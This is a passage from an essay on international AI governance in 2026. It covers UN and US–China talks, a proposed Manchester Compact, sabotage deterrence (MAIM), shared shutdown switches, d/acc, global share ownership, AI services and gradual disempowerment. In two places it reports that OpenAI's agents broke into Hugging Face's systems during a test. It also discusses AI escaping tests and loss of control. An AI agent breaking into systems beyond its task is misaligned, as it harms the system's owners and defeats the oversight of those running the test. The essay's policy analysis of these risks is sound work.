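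The UN's membership is as broad as it could be, but its commitments are shallow. In July, all UN members met in Geneva for their first meeting dedicated to AI governance (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). The Council can impose binding measures on every country, but the United States and China can each veto them.

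The experts and executives who addressed the Council mostly proposed specific kinds of cooperation. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems for verifying commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was more worried about a few companies and countries having far more powerful AI than everyone else, and wanted wider use of open-source tools. Altman and Amodei run companies that any strict regulator would restrain, so their support for common standards is weak evidence that they would accept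 a powerful regulator.

The US government rejects a world regulator for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The United States has also asked the G20, the group of the largest economies, not to govern AI. In September, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The American institute that evaluates AI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British equivalent gets.

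China says it wants the UN to have the central role. Its foreign ministry repeated this on 28 September, when a reporter asked whether new talks with Washington meant that Beijing was giving up its broader approach (Sputnik (2026), *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*). The reporter also mentioned an international organisation for AI cooperation that China had recently founded, after proposing a body of this kind in 2025. In November the ministry criticised closed and exclusive groups in AI, after the United States signed a supply-chain agreement with nine countries (Zeng (2026), *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

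This position has obvious advantages for China, which has a veto in the Security Council and many partners in the General Assembly. It may also be compatible only with a weak institution. Chatham House argues that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to secret model weights and training methods. If so, the two governments disagree about the UN but object to inspectors for similar reasons.

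Britain has taken a middle course. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, whose directors had just warned him about the lack of reliable ways to control AI.

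The compact needs no new world agency, which may make it easier to accept. But Burnham hopes to have it signed at a G20 summit in November 2027. If AI that can replace a company's research staff arrives that year, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the compact could come too late to influence how companies first use that AI.

| Initiative | Supporters | Main functions | A new institution? |
|---|---|---|---|
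| September call | 21 countries and the European Commission | Standards, verification, emergency meetings | Worth exploring |
| Paris Declaration | Nine countries and nine companies | Evaluation, risk management, incident reports | Possibly a "cooperation mechanism" |
| China's approach | China | Broad governance with the UN at the centre | Has founded its own cooperation organisation |
| US–China dialogue | The United States and China | Alerts, exchange of testing methods | No |
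| Manchester Compact | Britain, for the G20 to agree | Human control, disclosure, independent checks | No |

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The White House calls its talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that "super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not just for machines far cleverer than people. The White House says both leaders agreed to use the term, but Chinese officials have continued to say "artificial intelligence".

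China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks (Qin, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had said that they had also agreed on an emergency line for AI incidents. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm this, its spokesman suggested asking the responsible department (Yicai, 2026, *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？*). The White House then issued a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and a channel for incidents, with the next exchange due by November.

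The fact sheet doesn't define an incident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Stanciuc reports that they took about 17,600 actions there over five days. Both companies are American, and it is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about a case like this or what Beijing would do with the information. Bessent wanted each government to warn the other quickly if one of its models caused serious trouble. But two days before the leaders met again, neither government had announced who would run the channel or how the other side should respond to a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

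Bessent also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports.

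The next day Bessent announced a more specific agreement between the leaders, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (edited by Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention a military pledge. It reports that Xi called for cooperation on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. As of late November, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

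Neither government appears to have published the results of a separate dialogue session in November, so the known outcome is a shared principle with no public procedure for checking it. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The talks are still valuable because a warning from one government could stop the other from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but they are far from oversight of either country's AI.

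### Which jobs need a single body

Definitions benefit most from being the same everywhere. If one country reports every attempt by an AI to escape a test and another reports only successful escapes, nobody can compare their figures or tell whether the problem is growing. One scientific panel, without power over anyone, could maintain the definitions and publish a common assessment of the risks, using evidence from many independent laboratories. It would need to issue short updates every few months.

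Testing works better when several bodies do it, because testers who use different methods are less likely to all miss the same dangerous ability. If every tester used the same methods, developers could also more easily train models to pass the tests. Governments should therefore agree on how to report results and what counts as dangerous, but let testers choose their own methods.

Inspection of the most secret sites has the opposite problem, because every organisation that learns a secret might leak it. A single small inspectorate with staff from rival countries makes more sense here. The United States and China could run most of it, but other countries would need some staff there too, since the two superpowers might agree to overlook each other's violations.

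Emergency alerts must be fast, so governments should have several direct lines to one another and inform a wider body afterwards. If an AI were spreading through computer networks within hours, a world agency that had to consult its members before passing on a warning would be too slow to help. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 without a world body to run it.

Sharing the benefits of AI also works better with several suppliers. If one institution controlled poorer countries' access to advanced AI, it could use that control to make them obey on unrelated matters. Competing suppliers would give those countries a choice, but would also make it harder to punish a country that broke safety rules, because it could turn to another supplier. The suppliers could agree to all cut off access for a few violations, such as a secret attempt to build a banned system.

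The case for a single authority is strongest for enforcement, though enforcement is also the most dangerous job to give it. A body that could stop the United States or China from training a forbidden model would need more power than either would willingly hand over, and nobody could easily restrain it afterwards. None of the governments' 2026 proposals would create such a body. For now, countries would have to punish violations together, through trade and control of chips. Baruch feared that a veto would let the strongest countries escape punishment, and they still could without a stronger authority.

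## Arrangements that keep several centres of power

Countries that don't trust a world authority could restrain one another directly. They could threaten to wreck any project that tried to dominate the world, strengthen their defences, or buy shares in one another's AI companies. Developers could also build AI as a collection of limited services instead of one general agent. All of these plans are meant to keep power divided.

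### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage any rival's bid to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on its rival's laboratories. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack the data centre's computers, and finally bomb the building, with each step serving as a warning that worse could follow.

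Deterrence by threat of sabotage works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name a trigger for sabotage, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems develop their successors with no human involvement. A large data centre is easy to find, but chips running a recursion look much like chips serving customers, so a state would need spies or inspectors inside the company. The trigger is also harder to recognise than it was in 2025, because AI agents already do much of the daily research at leading companies.

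AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state could miss a rival's breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any month that a rival is starting recursive AI self-improvement. If spies raise the alarm in 90% of the months when this is happening and 5% of the months when it isn't, about 73% of their alarms will be false.

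The threat is credible because AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja note that data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and chip supply chains are fragile. The Iran war has provided some evidence of this vulnerability. Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in September, months after Iranian attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). But Iran was already at war, its targets were close by, and it wanted to cause economic pain, as CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) explains. A country that bombed data centres in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia would be attacking a nuclear power.

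The Emirates are now considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if these projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

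### How deterrence could start a war

Even a credible threat might not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that giving up an AI project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. A state that expected sabotage to succeed 70% of the time might still go ahead, because it would have a 30% chance of becoming supreme. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the project and push it towards less dangerous methods. If the state hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know what it intended and could consider "sober next steps", which could well include war.

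Nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to a race to AGI, for reasons that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out in a mathematical model. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy. The attacker loses I by attempting it, and a further D from retaliation if it fails. The strike makes sense only if victory is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, victory must be worth over 9,100 if the strike has a 10% chance of working, but only about 122 if it has a 90% chance. Weapons that can survive a first strike, such as those on submarines, therefore make both sides safer. The loser of a race to AGI would have no equivalent, because it couldn't retaliate once the winner dominated it. It would have to attack earlier, when it was less sure what its rival was doing.

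Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on striking first, not retaliation. They argue that a race to superintelligence would provoke attacks anyway, and that clear warnings and inspections would make mistaken attacks less likely. That is a good defence if governments already see the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, questions whether states have enough foresight to respond this way. If they don't, promoting MAIM could create some of the fear it is supposed to manage.

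Some strategists at RAND want to make AI harder to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) call for a more resilient AI ecosystem, inspired by what stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war. Their approach is safer if AGI gives its first owner a modest advantage, but if the advantage is decisive, resilience would also protect the project that was about to dominate everyone else.

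### Adding a shared institution

A proposal called Multi-Sovereign MAIM combines deterrence with an international organisation. The organisation would gather most of the world's advanced chips in a few remote sites, develop AI there and monitor how its members used the AI. It could cut off any member that broke the rules. Members would also have remote switches, and perhaps 30% of members acting together could shut down a dangerous project, even one run by the organisation. As a last resort, a state with strong enough forces could bomb the site.

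Requiring several members to act together would prevent many mistaken shutdowns. If each of ten members independently had a 5% chance of wrongly wanting a shutdown, the chance that at least three would want one would be about 1%. The United States and China also couldn't protect a dangerous project just by agreeing to ignore it.

However, the organisation would control nearly all of the world's most powerful AI, so power would stay divided only while the switches worked. If its leaders found a way to disable them, the members could restrain it only with bombs. The United States and China would also have to give up control of their chips. Under the proposal, Britain and France would pressure them by announcing, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI development might prompt intervention. Such warnings from nuclear powers could encourage cooperation, but also secrecy.

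### Technology that favours defence

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers to make attacks less effective. He introduced this approach, called d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and later defined it as "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration" (Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*). "Differentiated" means speeding up protective technologies rather than all technologies equally.

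People need a powerful ruler to protect them when attack is easy, but small groups can look after themselves when defence is easy, as Swiss communities could behind their mountains. Buterin therefore favours defences such as cleaner indoor air, secure software and better ways for the public to check facts. Work on these can start without a treaty, and most would be useful even if AI turned out to be much less dangerous than he fears.

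Some dangers lack a good defence. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss engineered pathogens, infrastructure with unpatched software, and missiles. A hostile superintelligence is another such danger.

| Danger | Possible defence | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Air filters, faster vaccines | A virus can spread around the world before most people have protection |
| Attacks on power and water systems | AI that finds and fixes flaws | Operators may be unable to update old equipment quickly |
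| Nuclear missiles | Interceptors | An attacker can add warheads and decoys |
| Hostile superintelligence | Secure computers, other AI systems | It might attack in a way that nobody had foreseen |

People have often built defences after a first disaster showed what was needed. That won't work if humanity can't recover from the first disaster.

If defence is too weak, Buterin's fallback is a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99%. A 90% cut would make a one-month training run take ten months. Industrial AI chips would need regular signed approval from several international bodies. Each approval would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies could not switch off only one country's chips, which makes the power harder to abuse. But the pause is still a form of central control, so even d/acc would need some of the control it is meant to avoid.

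### Shares in AI companies

Power can also be divided by spreading ownership. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests that one or more companies should develop AGI under ordinary corporate law and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. Each country's share might be capped at, say, 20%. Foreign governments would then have less reason to race against the companies or sabotage them, and wealthy investors everywhere would have a reason to oppose nationalisation. Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo" and is not strongly convinced of it.

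He argues that it would be fairer than an American government project. He measures fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He puts global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. A project that all Americans controlled equally would score 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would have no part in it. But a poor American, who might own no shares, would have a vote in a national project. Most poor people elsewhere would have no direct influence in either case, though governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

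Owning shares doesn't guarantee control. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of share, carrying one, ten and 1,000 votes each. If a company issued 900 million of the lowest class and one million of the highest, holders of the highest would own 0.1% of the company but have 53% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes as well as profits to be widely spread, but founders have little reason to agree. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders, for example, generally can't decide the outcome of any vote. Many people also own shares through funds, whose managers vote for them. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies.

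The host government could also overrule the owners by blocking a product, restricting exports or seizing the company. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments a joint veto. If nine countries each sent regular coded messages, and the data centres needed messages from at least four of them to keep running, any six countries could shut them down. This would give foreign investors real power, but the power would come from being able to shut down the data centres rather than from owning shares, and the United States would have to accept the arrangement.

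Bostrom also expects that, in a fast intelligence explosion, much would depend on the judgement of a few executives and officials. Shareholders who vote once a year might have no chance to intervene, so open investment shares profits much better than it shares control.

### Services instead of a general agent

Power might also be easier to divide if nobody needed to build a single all-purpose AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which separate services do different tasks. One service might translate documents, another might design bridges, and a third might check the designs. If people needed something new, services that develop AI could build it. According to *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), this comprehensive range of services would provide the generality expected of AGI.

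A service with a limited task and budget has less reason to seek power than an agent with a long-term goal. People could compare plans from several services and choose one without letting any of them run the whole project.

The agents built since then match this description only in part. They do a growing share of AI research, and companies run many copies on separate tasks that end when the work is done. But one general model can now translate, design and check, and customers give it whole jobs because supervising every step takes time. Task limits have also proved unreliable. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

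*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) calls Drexler's ideas important but is sceptical of many of his conclusions. One reason is that some jobs, such as running a company, are hard to split into separate tasks. AI services also wouldn't necessarily spread power. Drexler expected automated research to keep improving technology, including AI, so an intelligence explosion could happen without a general agent. The owner of the best research services could then get far ahead of everyone else, or have those services build a general agent.

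### Losing control when nobody takes it

These arrangements mostly guard against someone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose power even if nobody seized it. Competition would push companies and governments to replace people with AI. Economies, cultures and states serve people because they depend on people, and each replacement would weaken that dependence.

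Companies need workers, and workers influence what companies produce by spending their wages. Suppose wages make up 60 of 100 units of total income. If AI raises total income to 1,000 and wages stay at 60, workers are no poorer, but their share falls from 60% to 6%. Companies would then have much less reason to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues cite a similar scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which companies automate to work faster and prefer to deal with other automated companies. A company that waited for a person to approve every contract would lose business. Automated industries might eventually supply one another with everything they needed and have little use for human customers.

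Until now, ideas have spread through people, so an idea that quickly destroyed its followers could not spread far. AI can now write stories, recommend them and discuss them with other AI systems, so ideas might spread even if they harmed everyone who believed them. People might also come to rely on AI for advice and friendship, which would give AI systems more influence over what people want.

A state could also come to need its people less without a coup. Governments that rely on oil revenue can often be less responsive to their citizens. The same could happen to a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies and used AI for policing and administration. Elections might continue, but politicians would have less to fear from ignoring the result.

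Each loss would make the others harder to reverse. Voters might ask their government to slow automation, but the government would depend on taxes from AI companies, and those companies could use AI to persuade the voters to change their minds. A government that slowed automation anyway might fall behind a rival that did not.

One reply is that people would still own the machines. Dividends could replace wages, and shareholders could tell companies to serve human needs. This makes Bostrom's proposal more attractive, as long as ordinary people own enough shares. But property rights depend on the state, and a state that no longer needed its citizens might stop enforcing theirs.

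Well-aligned AI would probably warn people and help them organise, and that could make a large difference. But an honest AI adviser might still tell a company to automate before its competitors did. Every AI could serve its own user faithfully while the users together made themselves less powerful. To avoid that, the users would need an agreement they could enforce.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption that AI progress would continue without interruption while people gradually lost power. Chip factories and data centres need investment, electricity and a stable society. If mass unemployment or political unrest disrupted these, progress might stall and give people time to regain control. This is a serious objection, though a stall caused by social collapse would not be a good outcome.

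None of the four arrangements would prevent gradual disempowerment by itself. Deterrence might stop a rival from building superintelligence, but both sides could still automate their economies for fear of falling behind. Defensive technology protects people from attack, but it doesn't help them when employers no longer need their work. Limited services can replace workers just as effectively as a general agent can. Wide ownership would help more, but only while owners could enforce their rights.

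Governments could reserve some jobs for people, such as judging trials and commanding armies. If human decisions were slower or worse than AI's, each government would worry that its rivals would cheat by using AI. A single world authority would have no rivals to worry about, but it could still replace its own officials and soldiers with AI.
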